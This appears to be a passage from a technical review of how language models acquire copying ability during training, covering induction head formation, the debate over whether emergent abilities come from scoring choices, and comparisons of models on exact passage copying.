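The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 0.8 billion tokens. This is close to the 1 billion tokens after which Pythia models began to retrieve repeated nouns. Lv and colleagues' main setup used batches of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, for which the formula gives only about 0.4 billion. If the formula holds for that setup, the first induction heads formed well before the surge at 15 billion tokens. Lv and colleagues found that these heads formed in early layers before deeper ones, so success on the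 test may have depended on the later heads.

Models also need training text in which copying helps predict the next token. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, no induction heads formed in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated token pairs. The team then generated artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less.

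Model size can affect how early in training a model learns other tasks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes models trained to recall and continue sequences of measurements from simulated systems. Larger models learned to do this after fewer examples, but models of every size learned it at about the same training loss. The larger models may have learned it earlier only because they reached that loss sooner.

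### Sudden gains and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Researchers cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the sudden gains described as emergent come from how researchers score the answers.

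Their argument starts from the observation that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, the probability of a correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is pᴸ, and the average number of errors is L(1 − p). The number of errors falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers can stay near zero and then rise quickly. In this invented example, the loss falls to a third with every tenfold increase in size:

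| Parameters | Loss per token | Errors in 100 tokens | Perfect copies of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.100 | 9.5 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.033 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.011 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 100 billion | 0.004 | 0.4 | 69% |

In a test with 50 strings, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and seem unable to copy, although it gets more than 90% of tokens right.

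Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

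The gain in exact copies is still real, but a researcher who had measured errors per token could have predicted it.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some thresholds remain when the score is continuous. They found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same training loss. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct answer began to rise at the same point, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the threshold.

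Chance differences between training runs can also produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not, although they differed only in random seed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded.

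The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure. Copying may show a similar split. Guo and colleagues' three RoPE transformers differed widely in how well they copied strings of identical letters, but three training runs are too few to show two separate groups.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly and repeatedly between good and bad performance on some tests during training, even when the score was the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers.

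Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to check a continuous score and look for earlier changes inside the model before they call a gain emergent. For copying, several studies allow such a check:

| Study | Score | Type | Result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Difference in loss between tokens 500 and 50 | Continuous | Sudden gain at 2.5–5 billion tokens |
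| Armeni and colleagues (2024) | Reduction in loss on repeated nouns | Continuous | Rapid gain from about 1 to 4 billion tokens in the larger models |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Attention to the correct earlier token | Continuous | Sudden gain |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Share of repeated tokens predicted correctly | All-or-nothing for each token | Sudden gain, slightly later |
| Lv and colleagues | Six tokens copied exactly | All-or-nothing for the whole answer | Surge at 15 billion tokens |

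The early jump appears in loss and in attention, so exact-match scoring does not cause it. Aoyama and colleagues' results also show how an all-or-nothing score makes the jump appear later. If the correct token rises from last to second place among 50,257 candidates, accuracy does not improve, because the model still picks another token.

Only the later surge depends on exact-match scoring. If errors are independent, the share of perfect six-token answers rises from 10% to 90% when the probability of getting each token right rises from 68% to 98%, which could happen gradually. The loss on the six tokens would show whether it did, but Lv and colleagues did not report it. The overall training loss can't show this, because copying random sequences is a tiny part of predicting ordinary text.

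### What size does not settle

After the early jump, more training does not reliably improve copying. Chen and colleagues found that TinyLlama-1.1B's score on dictionary search, where similar keys can mislead the model, peaked at about 0.53 after 419 billion tokens. The score then fluctuated and ended at 0.46 after 3 trillion tokens. Baichuan2-7B's average score across all their tasks that use information in the prompt hardly rose after 220 billion tokens, while its factual knowledge kept improving.

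Learning to copy can make a model worse at tasks where copying is wrong. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports this in Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, on a task where repeating a name gives the wrong answer. The models learned to copy names before they learned to suppress the copy, so their accuracy fell below chance for a time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also found that copying came first in OLMo-2-7B.

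Training on the right task can matter more than size. Zhang and colleagues compared three small open models with three commercial ones on copying passages exactly. They also gave the open models further training on such tasks, together with their CopyGen software:

| Model | Contracts | Biomedical papers | Contracts, after training with CopyGen | Papers, after training with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
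| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 68% | 91% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 96% | 94% |
| Ministral-8B | 19% | 41% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33% | 80% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 80% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 77% | – | – |

Doubling the size of Qwen3 improved accuracy on both biomedical papers and contracts. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, did no better than Qwen3-8B on biomedical papers, and all three small models overtook it after training. Without the extra training, CopyGen raised the small models' contract scores only to between 13% and 35%, so most of the gain on contracts came from the training.

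Architecture can also matter more than size. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters copied better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In models trained by Wen and colleagues, switching from RoPE to 2D-RoPE improved the copying of long, repetitive strings more than quadrupling the number of parameters did. Repetition remains a problem for leading commercial models, even though they are larger and more heavily trained.
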